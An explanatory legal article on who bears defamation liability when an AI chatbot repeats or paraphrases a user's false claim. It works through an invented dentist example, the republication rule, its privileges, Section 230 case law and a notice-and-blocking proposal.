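# Who is the speaker when an AI system repeats or paraphrases what a user said?

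## What does it mean for an AI system to repeat a user's words?

An AI system echoes a user when the substance of its output comes from something a user supplied, whether the system repeats that material word for word or rewords it. The material is usually called user content, and it includes text, documents or images that a user provides in the current conversation or in an earlier post. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than one billion people use language models each week, most often for help with writing. Echoes are routine in this kind of work, as when someone pastes in an email and asks for a politer version, or uploads a long complaint and asks for the main points.

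The legal difficulty starts when the user's content includes a false and damaging claim about a real person, who can sue over it under defamation law. When an AI system echoes the claim, the user chose the substance but a company's software produced the sentence that people read, so a court has to decide whether the statement belongs to the user, the company or both. More than one company may be involved. The developer trains the model. If another business runs the product, such as a bank whose help page uses an outside supplier's model, that business is the deployer.

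### How a prompt becomes an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of text, called a token, from the text before it. A token may be a whole word or part of one. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) describes how the model produces each reply. The model keeps no internal state between messages, so each time it starts from a context window, a limited span of text that holds the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the user's latest message. It then generates one token after another until it produces a token that means "stop". The software adds the finished answer to the window, where it becomes part of the input for the next answer.

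Text from outside the conversation can also enter the context window. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system runs a search, adds the results to the context window and uses them to answer (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, 2023). For example, a review that one customer wrote last year can enter the context window of a stranger's conversation.

The model receives the application developer's instructions and the user's content as a single sequence. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) writes this input as x = s‖u, where s is the instructions, u is the user's content and ‖ means joining end to end. The formal definition labels each position as trusted or untrusted depending on where it came from, but the same function E turns every token into a list of numbers, whoever wrote it.

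Companies add markers to the text a model reads. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists reserved tokens that mark the start of the user's turn and the assistant's turn. OpenAI publishes a code library that turns separate system, developer and user messages into one run of tokens for the model to continue. According to OpenAI's reference pages for programmers, system and developer instructions take precedence over the user's. These markers separate one turn from the next but do not show who wrote what inside a turn. A user who types a request, pastes in a colleague's email and adds a comment underneath will usually send all three as one block.

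A language model also quotes a message by generating it token by token, whereas a mail server forwards one by copying its characters. The model usually gets the tokens right because the original is in its context window, but the method doesn't guarantee an exact copy. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that training reduces the average error per token, which is a different goal from making one long output perfectly correct. Training a model to be helpful and concise may also lead it to summarise when the user wanted a copy.

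Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured how often models exactly reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and computer code, along with random strings of characters. Three small models, used as released, copied the text exactly about 52% of the time on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model in the test, reached 56% on contract clauses. Some copies had errors in the middle, such as a lower-case p in place of a capital P in a random string, and others stopped too early or continued past the end. These figures overstate the problem for everyday quotation because the passages were long and the contract task also required the model to find the right clause and fit it into a structured format. Extra training on the task raised all three small models above 90% on contracts. A model will seldom garble a six-word sentence. But even an exact quotation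 is newly generated text, so the comparison with a mail server or a photocopier is awkward.

Henderson and colleagues distinguish extractive systems, which copy their wording directly from a source, from abstractive ones, which paraphrase. Google's "featured snippets", which copy a passage from a web page and show it above the search results, are extractive. Copying the exact words can still change the message. In one case Henderson and colleagues checked, a search for what to do when someone has a seizure returned a list of things *not* to do, presented as things to do. Most chatbots are abstractive, and users don't fully control their wording. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that small changes to a prompt can change the output, and that the same prompt can produce different outputs.

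### Where an echo can go

In the simplest case, an AI system repeats or paraphrases material to the person who supplied it, and nobody else needs to see the result. For example, a chatbot may restate a question before answering it or summarise a letter the user has uploaded.

Other echoes go into a text that the user will send on, such as a review, a reference or a complaint to a regulator. The user can correct the draft before sending it, but only if they notice what has changed. Abdulhai and colleagues had three commercial models revise 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT. The meaning shifted even when the models were told to fix only the grammar. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps" America was not ready for them. The grammar edit removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks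 did not outweigh the benefits.

Small changes also accumulate when a model edits a document repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of edits in which the second should exactly undo the first, and compared the document before and after. After 20 edits, the best models of early 2026 had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. In the main test, the models had no tools and output the modified files directly. In principle, a model could use a search-and-replace program and leave the rest of the document untouched, but four models that had a basic set of such tools did slightly worse.

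An AI system editing a draft can also include words that the user never meant to send. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, had 20 models edit a pasted text with a stray comment typed on the line below it. Every model sometimes worked the comment into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. One comment, "I barely slept last night", became a remark about a sleepless night in a revised technical question. Explicit markers around the pasted text reduced the rate in 19 of the 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, for which it fell from 19% to 2%. The test comments were all harmless, but an unkind remark about a named colleague could presumably be included in the same way, and the user might then send it to other people without meaning to.

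An echo can also reach a different user through a retrieved post, a shared file, or a chatbot's public reply on a social network. The new reader may never have seen the original and may not know who wrote it, and the writer has no chance to check the output.

Finally, an echo can be an altered image. A user uploads a photograph of a real person and asks for a change, and the system returns a new picture with the same face. Justia's *Defamation Law* includes photographs and other visual representations among the forms a defamatory statement may take.

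### What defamation requires

*Defamation*, part of a legal guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, lists four elements that a person suing for defamation in the United States typically has to prove. The list comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow.

A defamation claim requires a false and reputation-damaging statement of fact about the person suing. The Digital Media Law Project distinguishes damage to reputation from language that is merely insulting or offensive.

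The statement must be published, which here means communicated to at least one person other than the person it is about. A private message is enough.

Defamation requires fault by whoever published the statement. It also requires harm, although courts presume financial loss for some categories of accusation, as CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)* explains. Accusations of professional misconduct are a traditional example.

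The level of fault that a person suing for defamation must show depends on who they are. A private individual ordinarily has to show negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public official or public figure has to show actual malice, which the U.S. Supreme Court defined in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The term does not refer to spite. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the Court held that publishers cannot claim this protection against a private individual merely because the subject is of public interest.

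Both levels concern what somebody knew or should have done, but software has no state of mind. In *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), the lawyers T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson expect courts to ask instead whether the company was reckless in designing or training the model, or failed to correct a false output after someone reported it.

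### The dentist example

In an invented case, Ana types into a chatbot, "I heard Dr. Reed reuses needles." Dr. Reed is a local dentist, and the claim is false. Five possible outputs show how much the repetition of her words can vary.

- **Output A** quotes the sentence back to Ana.
- **Output B** polishes it into a review, which Ana posts.
- **Output C** summarises it as "Dr. Reed reuses needles".
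- **Output D** adds a disciplinary record that does not exist.
- **Output E** repeats Ana's posted review to another user, Ben.

Output A keeps Ana's words, and only she reads it. Ana chose to post output B, but the system chose its phrasing. Output C drops only the words "I heard" from her sentence, which makes a rumour read as a fact. The record in output D is not an echo because it didn't come from a user, although Ana's message prompted it. Output E reaches someone who has never dealt with Ana, in a conversation she doesn't know about.

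The possible speakers are Ana, the developer, the deployer and, if the system retrieved a post, the post's author. Ana also wrote the retrieved post in output E, but a stranger could just as easily have written it. The chatbot is not a possible speaker. Henderson and colleagues stress that AI systems are not persons and describe them as conduits for the training data, the developer's choices in training and random variation.

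More than one of these parties may be held responsible for the same sentence. Legal experts told The Daily Record (2025) that developers, platforms and users could all face defamation claims, depending on how much humans were involved. *Defamation in the AI Age*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes a hypothetical news story that confuses two college football players with the same name. The wronged player sues the writer, the newspaper and the AI platform. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that courts might treat a model and the user who prompts it as "some kind of co-creators", though he sees no clear precedent for that status.

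For Dr. Reed, the answer determines whom to sue. If the statement is Ana's alone, Dr. Reed has to find Ana, who may have posted under a false name and may have little money to pay damages. A company is easier to find and more likely to be able to pay. Under American law, someone who repeats another person's defamatory statement is ordinarily as liable as the original speaker, but Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

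The answer also affects who has a reason to prevent the harm. Ana can check the rumour before she posts it. The deployer can decide whether its product retrieves old reviews about named people, and the developer can train the model to keep the words "I heard" and not to invent records. Each is more likely to do so if they bear the consequences of a mistake. However, Henderson and colleagues warn that a company worried about defamation suits might simply tune its model to be positive about everyone, which would also suppress true accusations.

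## Is someone who repeats a falsehood liable for it?

Someone who repeats a falsehood is usually liable for it. Under section 578 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, anyone who repeats or otherwise republishes a defamatory statement is "subject to liability as if he had originally published it" (reproduced in Yale Law Tech, 2021). This republication rule applies to professional publishers as well as to gossips. *Republication in the Internet age*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, gives the example of newspapers that print defamatory advertisements or letters to the editor.

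Someone who repeats a falsehood can be liable for it even if they name the source. *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, uses the example of Don, who writes that Teresa alleges Paul committed armed robbery. Don's sentence is literally true, because Teresa made the allegation. But if Paul is innocent, he can often sue Don and win. Expressing doubt may not protect Don either. In *Martin v. Wilson Publishing Co.* (1985), a Rhode Island newspaper reported a rumour that a local developer was guilty of arson. The court held that the report could be defamatory even though the newspaper added that some residents were stretching the facts.

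English courts reach the same result through the repetition rule. In *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964), Lord Devlin wrote that for libel purposes "a hearsay statement is the same as a direct statement". The Court of Appeal applied the rule in *Stern v Piper and Others* (1996), where a newspaper had reported allegations that a man was not paying his debts. The newspaper argued that its report was true because the man was being sued for debt. The court held that extracts from the papers in a pending lawsuit could not justify the report.

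Under either rule, a court judging the sentence "Ana says that Dr. Reed reuses needles" would ask whether Dr. Reed reuses needles. It would not matter that Ana really said so.

Courts justify the rule mainly by the harm that repetition does. In *Curistan v Times Newspapers Ltd* (2008), Lady Justice Arden said in the Court of Appeal that its purpose was to protect the individual's right to a reputation. The trial judge had pointed to the size of the audience, because a politician's remarks in Parliament would have done little damage if a newspaper had not repeated them. The rule also has a practical reason, since if attribution were enough, a newspaper could print any accusation that it found somebody willing to make.

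Under the republication rule, Paul still has to prove the other elements of defamation, including fault, so Don may escape liability if he reasonably believed Teresa. Section 230 also protects many people and companies that repeat someone else's words online. Where it does not apply, a repeater needs one of the common-law exceptions.

### Exceptions for repeating an accusation

The **fair report** privilege protects a substantially accurate and even-handed account of official proceedings, such as a trial or a council meeting. In many American states, it applies even when the reporter knows a witness is probably lying, because the public has an interest in knowing what people tell the courts and the government.

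*Curistan* shows how a court decides whether a report is privileged. The Sunday Times had reported an MP's accusations against a Northern Ireland businessman and added findings from its own investigation. The businessman argued that the newspaper had embellished the speech. The trial judge held that the passages about the speech were privileged. The newspaper was free to summarise the speech and select from it, and its readers could tell the MP's accusations from the newspaper's own material.

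An AI system could meet these requirements, since they concern the text more than its author. However, a chatbot often blends a court ruling, several web pages and the user's remarks into one paragraph. Readers may then be unable to tell which parts come from the ruling, a problem the Sunday Times avoided. English law also withdraws the privilege from a publisher who acts with malice, and a court would have to look for malice in the people who run the system.

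Two pending American suits may test how accurate an AI summary has to be. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes claims by Sergii Grybniak against Google and X, the social network that offers the chatbot Grok. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A federal court ruled for the SEC on registration but found that the fraud allegations raised factual disputes, and Grybniak then settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the suits, the companies' AI systems told users that a court had held Grybniak responsible for fraud or deception. One Grok answer attributed the claim to both the SEC and a federal court ruling. According to the post, the reference to the SEC was accurate, but the one to the court was apparently wrong.

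The privilege also depends on how accurately the output reports the original decision, not the user's account of it. If Ana uploads a real decision of the dental board and the system summarises it correctly, the summary has a good claim to be a fair report. If she instead types her own mistaken account of the decision, even an exact copy of that account is an inaccurate report of the decision. A careful journalist would look up the original, but a chatbot may have only Ana's message. Output D describes a disciplinary record that does not exist, so there is no proceeding for it to report.

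A privilege that protects the original speaker does not automatically protect someone who repeats the words. In *LaMon v. City of Westport*, a city put a court file in a public library. The court treated this as a new publication outside the court proceedings and found that no privilege covered it.

Some courts also recognise a **neutral reportage** privilege, which protects reports of accusations made outside official proceedings. In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects accurate and disinterested reporting of serious charges that a responsible, prominent organisation makes against a public figure. The protection applies even if the reporter seriously doubts the charges.

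Most courts that have considered this privilege, including New York's highest court, have rejected it. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court did so in *Norton v. Glenn* (2004). A city councilman had falsely accused the council president and the mayor of sexual misconduct. A newspaper reported the accusations accurately, printed a denial and did not endorse them. The court still let the suit against the newspaper continue, and the newspaper could be liable if it had published the accusations knowing they were probably false.

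The *Edwards* version would not cover output E, in which a chatbot repeats Ana's review to Ben, because Ana is not a prominent organisation and Dr. Reed is not a public figure. Some courts have gone further, protecting reports about private individuals on matters of public concern or reports of accusations by anyone who is not anonymous. Keith Buell, in *Start Spreading the News*, criticises the limit to reputable accusers because disreputable people and websites also play a significant part in public debate.

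Even the broader versions fit an AI system badly, because the privilege exists for accusations that are newsworthy whether or not they are true. A developer can train a model to name the accuser, include the denial and avoid taking sides, but a system that retrieves reviews automatically does not check whether an accusation is of that kind unless someone has designed it to. Voters could learn something about the councilman from his charges in *Norton* even if the charges were false, while a stranger's remark about a dentist's needles is useful to Ben only if it is true. Where no privilege applies, a general warning is little help. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that a publisher who prints an accusation together with the response already tells readers that the accusation may be wrong, and can be liable anyway.

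Newspapers have long printed stories from news agencies without checking each one. In *Layne v. Tribune Co.* (1933), the Florida Supreme Court held that a newspaper was not liable for reprinting an agency's report unless it had acted carelessly or recklessly. Courts that accept this "wire-service defence" generally require that the agency was reputable and that the newspaper had no obvious reason to doubt the story and did not substantially change it.

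A chatbot that displays a news agency's story word for word might qualify for the wire service defence, but one that repeats a customer's review would not, because no news organisation has checked the review. Paraphrasing an agency story could also defeat the defence, since a paraphrase may count as a substantial change. Courts also expect an editor to notice when a story looks wrong on its face, so a company with no human editor would need to show that its system had another way to catch such stories.

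**Rumours told as rumours.** Section 602 of the Restatement is closer to the dentist example. It protects someone who passes on a rumour if they describe it as a rumour and the circumstances make it reasonable to pass it on. In the Restatement's example, a parent tells a daughter that, according to rumour, her fiancé is an embezzler. The parent keeps the privilege even if they think the rumour is false.

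Whether the repetition is reasonable depends on the relationship between the two people, the importance of the interests at stake and the harm the rumour is likely to do. Ben has a serious interest in whether his dentist uses clean needles. But a company that gives the same answer to every stranger who asks has a weaker relationship with Ben than a friend does, and it can do Dr. Reed more harm. The wording also matters, because the company could try to rely on section 602 if the output keeps "I heard", but not if it states the rumour as fact, as output C does.

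### Repeating Ana's words to Ana

Output A quotes Ana's sentence back to her, and nobody else sees it. It may still be a publication, because section 577 of the Restatement requires only one recipient other than the person defamed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* explains that courts have always applied this rule to personal letters and telephone calls, so a private chatbot answer can qualify.

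In *Pullman v Hill and Co* (1891), the English Court of Appeal held that even dictating a defamatory letter to a typist was enough.

Ana is not Dr. Reed, so output A appears to meet the definition, and neither *Pullman* nor section 577 excludes a reader who already knows the accusation. However, the typist in *Pullman* received the words from someone else. Output A is closer to the typist reading the letter back to the employer who dictated it, and there seems to be no leading decision on that situation. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement, is revising the defamation sections in a project that will cover internet-related issues, according to its *Torts* page.

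Even if output A is a publication, Dr. Reed would struggle to win damages. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies* explains that most states allow a libel claim without proof of financial loss. But under the First Amendment, a private individual who sues over a matter of public concern and proves only negligence must show damage to reputation and a resulting financial loss or emotional distress. A dentist's hygiene is very likely a matter of public concern, and Ana typed the rumour herself, so output A cannot have introduced her to it. Dr. Reed would not have to show such harm after proving that the company acted recklessly, but a single answer to the person who supplied the words would hardly justify a lawsuit.

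The legal position changes if Dr. Reed or someone working for Dr. Reed writes the prompt. An answer that only Dr. Reed sees is not published. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), for example, the Delaware Superior Court judge let the case proceed but noted that it was still uncertain whether anyone except the plaintiff had received the disputed answers.

An answer to Dr. Reed's lawyer or assistant is different, because *§ 6.4.4.1 Publication*, from an Arizona legal treatise, states that a communication to the defamed person's agent is still a publication. The company's better argument is consent. Under section 583 of the Restatement, a person who consents to the publication of defamatory matter about themselves cannot sue over it. Section 584 makes an exception for an honest inquiry into what the defendant has been saying. If an assistant asks, "What do people say about Dr. Reed?", to find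 out whether the chatbot is spreading the rumour, the request probably falls within that exception. The consent defence is much stronger if the assistant types the accusation and tells the system to repeat it, because the assistant then learns only that the system can copy a sentence.

### When Ana posts the polished review

When Ana posts output B, she publishes it to everyone who reads the review. Hearing the rumour from somebody else or having a chatbot improve her prose is no defence. Dr. Reed would still have to prove that Ana was at fault, for example that she negligently posted such a serious rumour without checking it. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) notes that suits against people who republish AI output fit traditional defamation law more naturally than suits against AI companies, although courts have not yet settled what counts as negligence here.

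The company may also be liable for what Ana does with the draft. Under section 576 of the Restatement, someone who publishes a defamatory statement can be responsible for the harm caused when another person repeats it, if the repetition was reasonably foreseeable. Courts may consider that people are known to repeat discreditable stories about their neighbours, and whether the first speaker asked for the information not to be passed on. Courts in California, Iowa and the District of Columbia have accepted this kind of liability. This appears to be the majority view, although a federal appeals court declined to apply it in *Fashion Boutique of Short Hills v. Fendi USA* (2002).

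Swan Turton's *The Victoria Beckham slander case* describes an English suit in which the owners of a memorabilia shop alleged that Beckham had told customers that an autograph was fake. They sought damages for business they said they lost because of press coverage of the remarks. The Court of Appeal quoted a leading textbook, according to which a speaker can be liable for repetition that they authorised or intended.

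Foreseeability is easy to show for output B because Ana asked for a review, and people write reviews to post them. Causation is harder to show because the company's system got the accusation from Ana, whereas in an ordinary section 576 case the person who repeats the accusation learned it from the defendant. If Ana would have posted her original sentence anyway, the polished version may have added little to the harm. Dr. Reed's case against the company would be stronger if the system had removed "I heard" or made the accusation more persuasive.

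Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* (2023) lists possible defences for the AI company in the first American suit over a chatbot's invented accusations. The company could argue that a chatbot, like a word processor, only helps to produce a draft, which the user then decides whether to publish. It could also argue that the user's prompts make the user an active participant in creating the statement. These arguments are stronger in Ana's case, because she supplied the accusation. But a word processor does not choose the words of a review, and the drafting argument does not explain why sending the text to Ana falls outside section 577. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the platform, the user or nobody publishes an answer to a prompt.

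### Repeating the review to Ben

Output E is the clearest case of republication. Ben did not know about the accusation until the chatbot repeated it. The words "one reviewer says" no more excuse the company than they would a newspaper. The company might argue that it is only a distributor, which passes on other people's words without controlling them and is liable only if it knows or has reason to know of the defamation.

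Ana could also be liable for the harm output E causes, because section 576 covers foreseeable repetition. She posted the review publicly, and anyone who does that today can reasonably expect search engines and chatbots to repeat it.

If a hundred people ask Ben's question, Dr. Reed might have a hundred claims or only one. Traditionally, every communication of a defamatory statement was a separate publication. Most American states now make an exception for mass communications, called the single publication rule. Section 577A of the Restatement, which the court quotes in *Graham v. Today's Spirit*, treats one edition of a newspaper or one broadcast as a single publication. Without this rule, a publisher could face a separate suit over every copy, and the time limit for suing would start again whenever someone read an old issue. A morning and an evening edition still count as two publications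 because the second reaches a new group of readers.

Courts have generally extended the rule to web pages. In *Firth v. State of New York* (2001), which appears in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Noteworthy cases* (2008), a New York court held that an online report is not republished each time someone views it.

A chatbot's answer seems more like a reply from a database than a web page. In *Swafford v. Memphis Individual Practice Association* (1998), a health plan had reported a doctor to a national data bank for alleged substandard care. The data bank released the report only when a hospital or another authorised body asked for it. The defendants argued that the one-year time limit for suing ran from the original report. The Tennessee Court of Appeals disagreed and held that each release gave the doctor a separate claim. It relied partly on a federal appeals court's reasoning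 that each new credit report to a lender causes a distinct injury.

A Florida appeals court disagreed and applied the single publication rule to the same data bank. Chatbots also differ from the data bank because anyone can use them. But a chatbot usually generates a new answer for each person, sometimes in different words, so it is difficult to describe all the answers as one edition. A stored answer that the company shows unchanged to every visitor would be easier to treat as a single publication.

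If courts follow *Swafford*, pressing "regenerate" creates a new publication too. Under the comments to section 577A, a repeated statement is a separate publication even when it goes to the same person. This would hardly matter for output A, because Ana would only be rereading her own rumour, but it could matter a great deal for output E. Suppose Ana posted her review three years ago in a state with a one-year time limit. Dr. Reed would probably be too late to sue her over the original post, but the company's answer to Ben this morning would be a new publication by a different publisher, and Dr. Reed would still have a year to sue over it.

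## What does the law expect of those who only pass words on?

The law expects less of people who pass on someone else's words without controlling them than of people who choose and edit what they publish. A bookshop that sells a libellous biography communicates the libel to its customers, as the author does, but the shop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the book was defamatory.

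The common law classifies those who handle a statement by how much control they have over it. A newspaper or publishing house is a **publisher** because it selects and edits what it prints. Traditionally, it could be liable for a libel even if it did not know the statement was false. Under the modern negligence standard, an American court can still ask whether a publisher should have checked a statement before printing it.

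A bookshop, newsstand or library is a **distributor**. Under section 581 of the Restatement, a distributor is liable for defamatory material only if it knows or has reason to know that the material is defamatory. "Reason to know" means having information from which a reasonable person would draw that conclusion. It does not include a duty to go looking. The California Supreme Court's *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) gives a practical reason for treating distributors differently from publishers: publishers usually know what is in their copy, but nobody can expect a distributor to know the details of everything it distributes.

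A telephone company is a **conduit**, which carries messages without taking part in their content. In *Lunney v. Prodigy Services Co.* (1999), an impostor opened accounts with the online service Prodigy in a teenager's name and sent a threatening email. New York's highest court compared Prodigy to a telephone company and held that it had not published the email. A conduit may not be liable even after someone complains. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974), the same court ruled for a telephone company whose equipment played recorded accusations to anyone who dialled in, although the victim had complained. Some judges use "conduit" loosely to include bookshops and other distributors.

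The distributor standard has constitutional support. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for possessing obscene books even if they did not know the contents. To avoid punishment, booksellers might have stocked only the few books they had inspected, and the public would have lost access to the rest.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

A federal court applied the same reasoning to an online service in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), which Seltzer reprints in *Too Much Speech or Not Enough*. CompuServe carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. Its publisher uploaded each issue directly, and an independent company managed the forum where it appeared. Rumorville described a rival as a "new start-up scam", and the rival sued CompuServe.

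The court compared CompuServe to a library and treated it as a distributor, because it had no chance to review an issue of the newsletter before subscribers could read it. The plaintiffs lost because they had no evidence that CompuServe knew or had reason to know about the statements. They also argued that someone had told CompuServe about possible hacking by people linked to the rival, but the court found this irrelevant because such a warning would not have concerned anything the newsletter had published.

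Prodigy lost on the same question four years later. An anonymous user of its "Money Talk" bulletin board had accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud. Users posted 60,000 messages a day on Prodigy's boards, too many for staff to read. But Prodigy screened posts automatically for offensive language and appointed "board leaders" who could delete messages that broke its rules. It also advertised itself as a family service and compared itself to a responsible newspaper. Ain (1995) held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that these choices made Prodigy a publisher, although bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookshops and libraries.

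Under the two decisions, a service took on more legal risk if it tried to remove harmful posts than if it left them alone. Justice Ain thought the market could solve this problem because customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the extra risk. His ruling settled Prodigy's status but not whether it was liable. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995), Stratton Oakmont then dropped its $200 million suit and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to overturn the ruling. In *Lunney*, New York's highest court was more lenient about moderation, reasoning that removing some vulgar messages would not make Prodigy responsible for all the others.

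### How Section 230 absorbed the distributor

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly to reverse *Stratton Oakmont*. The statute bars treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of someone else's content but does not mention distributors, so a service that ignored a complaint could arguably still be liable as a distributor.

Kenneth Zeran made that argument against America Online (AOL). In April 1995, an unknown person posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Zeran's telephone number. Zeran reported the hoax the same day, but more advertisements followed. By the end of the month, he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

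In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled for AOL in an opinion by Chief Judge Wilkinson. The court reasoned that only someone who publishes a statement can be liable for defamation, so distributors are a kind of publisher and Section 230 protects them too. A service remains protected after it receives a complaint, because it must then decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post, which is what publishers do.

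Wilkinson also gave practical reasons. A service that risked liability for keeping a post, but not for removing it, would tend to remove anything that drew a complaint. It might stop screening posts, because screening would alert it to more possible libels. And anyone who disliked a post could create the basis for a lawsuit by sending a notice.

The California Supreme Court followed *Zeran* in *Barrett*. Ilena Rosenthal, who ran an online discussion group, had reposted an article accusing a doctor of stalking a radio producer. Another doctor had warned Rosenthal that such messages were false. The court held that Section 230 protected her anyway, because the statute covers individual users as well as companies. It acknowledged that this had "troubling consequences" and left any change to Congress.

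Justice Clarence Thomas disputed *Zeran* in 2020, in a statement accompanying the US Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Malwarebytes v. Enigma Software*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Writes in Favor of a Narrow Reading* reproduces his argument, which rests on the statute's wording. The Act that contained Section 230 also made it a crime to knowingly display obscene material to children, even if a third party had created it. Thomas found it odd that Congress would expressly impose a form of distributor liability and abolish it in the same Act without saying so. *Stratton Oakmont* had also treated "publisher" and "distributor" as separate terms, and Congress used only "publisher" when it responded to that decision. The next part of Section 230 provides that no service shall "be held liable" for removing offensive material in good faith, and Congress could have used the same broad phrase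 for material that a service leaves up.

Thomas conceded that older sources sometimes blur the two categories, which gives *Zeran* some support. The law professor Eugene Volokh, commenting on the statement, preferred the broad immunity as policy and thought it defensible, but called Thomas's reading of the text forceful. Eric Goldman rejects the narrow reading, and his *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230* criticises a federal appeals court's opinion in *Calise v. Meta* for taking a similar view without considering the word "speaker", which appears beside "publisher" in the statute.

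No court appears to have held in 2025 or 2026 that an online service can be liable as a distributor for a user's defamatory post. The closest support comes from Judge Ryan Nelson of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In a nonbinding concurrence in *Doe v. Meta*, he urged courts to return to the traditional distinction between publishers and distributors (Forster, Parker and colleagues, 2026).

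The same court had ruled largely for X, formerly Twitter, in an August 2025 case involving two people who alleged that the company had left up sexual videos of them as children. Their lawyers at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation described the ruling as immunity for knowing distribution (NCOSE, 2026). X Corp. defended it in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) as the "longstanding consensus interpretation" of Section 230. According to Mealey's *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026), the Supreme Court declined to review the case in May 2026. That left the ruling in place but did not endorse its reasoning.

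Other plaintiffs have avoided Section 230 by suing over a company's own conduct. Two of the state-law claims against X survived because they did not necessarily require X to act as a publisher (MLex, *X Corp. says US Supreme Court shouldn't review sex-trafficking case*, 2026). In *Doe v. City of Warwick* (2025), a Rhode Island federal court allowed a claim that a company had negligently designed a service for sending anonymous tips to the police, a ruling Goldman criticises in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*. Neither decision would give Dr. Reed an ordinary defamation claim against a website that ignored a complaint about Ana's review.

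### Can an AI company be a distributor?

Distributor status would matter to an AI company mainly if courts decided that AI output falls outside Section 230, or if they adopted Thomas's reading of the statute. Under *Zeran*, Section 230 already bars claims against a service that merely passes on a user's words, so the service does not need the distributor standard.

The company's best argument, based on *Cubby*, is that it did not choose Ana's accusation and cannot have staff read every answer before a user sees it. Volokh notes in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that no employee writes, edits or even typesets the output. A deployer that runs another company's model has even less control over the wording, and its position is similar to that of CompuServe, which relied on outside companies for its forum and newsletter.

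However, CompuServe received a finished newsletter, whereas an AI company's system writes the text that the user reads. Section 581 covers those who only deliver or transmit what a third person has published, which poorly describes a company whose software composes a new sentence.

Volokh thinks AI companies should be at least as liable as bookshops, and sometimes more so, because they create the programs that produce the false statements and can do something to reduce them. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Volokh reports that Goldberg, a tort scholar, broadly agrees that AI companies are more exposed to liability than traditional platforms.

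The argument for treating the company as a distributor is strongest when the system retrieves Ana's review and quotes it exactly. Ana finished that text before Ben asked anything, and the company's software only selected and displayed it. A paraphrase is harder to defend because the company's system supplied the wording. Nobody published the disciplinary record in output D before the system produced it, so the company can't claim to have distributed someone else's statement.

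Conduit status is even less plausible. A telephone company carries a conversation between two people who chose to speak to each other. In output E, Ana never chose to address Ben, and the company's system selected Ana's review as an answer to Ben's question.

In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), an English judge held that Google was not a publisher of the short extracts shown under its search results, even after a complaint, because software produced them without human review. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, doubt that the decision is still a safe guide, since companies deliberately design and tune such software. In *Tamiz v Google*, decided after *Designtechnica*, the Court of Appeal accepted that Google could become a publisher of users' blog posts once it had notice of them.

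### Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal

If an AI company has a distributor's duties, it has to do something when it learns of a false statement. A bookshop can take a book off the shelf, but a chatbot may write the accusation again tomorrow in different words. In 2023, Volokh proposed a procedure for this, which works as follows:

1. The person the statement is about tells the company what its system has produced and why it is false.
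2. An employee makes a basic check. In Volokh's example, a chatbot has invented newspaper quotations and a federal prosecution, and a search of news archives and court records would find neither.
3. The company adds the false assertion to a table of assertions that its system should not output.
4. Whenever the model generates an answer, a separate program compares the answer with the table and removes any match. The company does not have to retrain the model.

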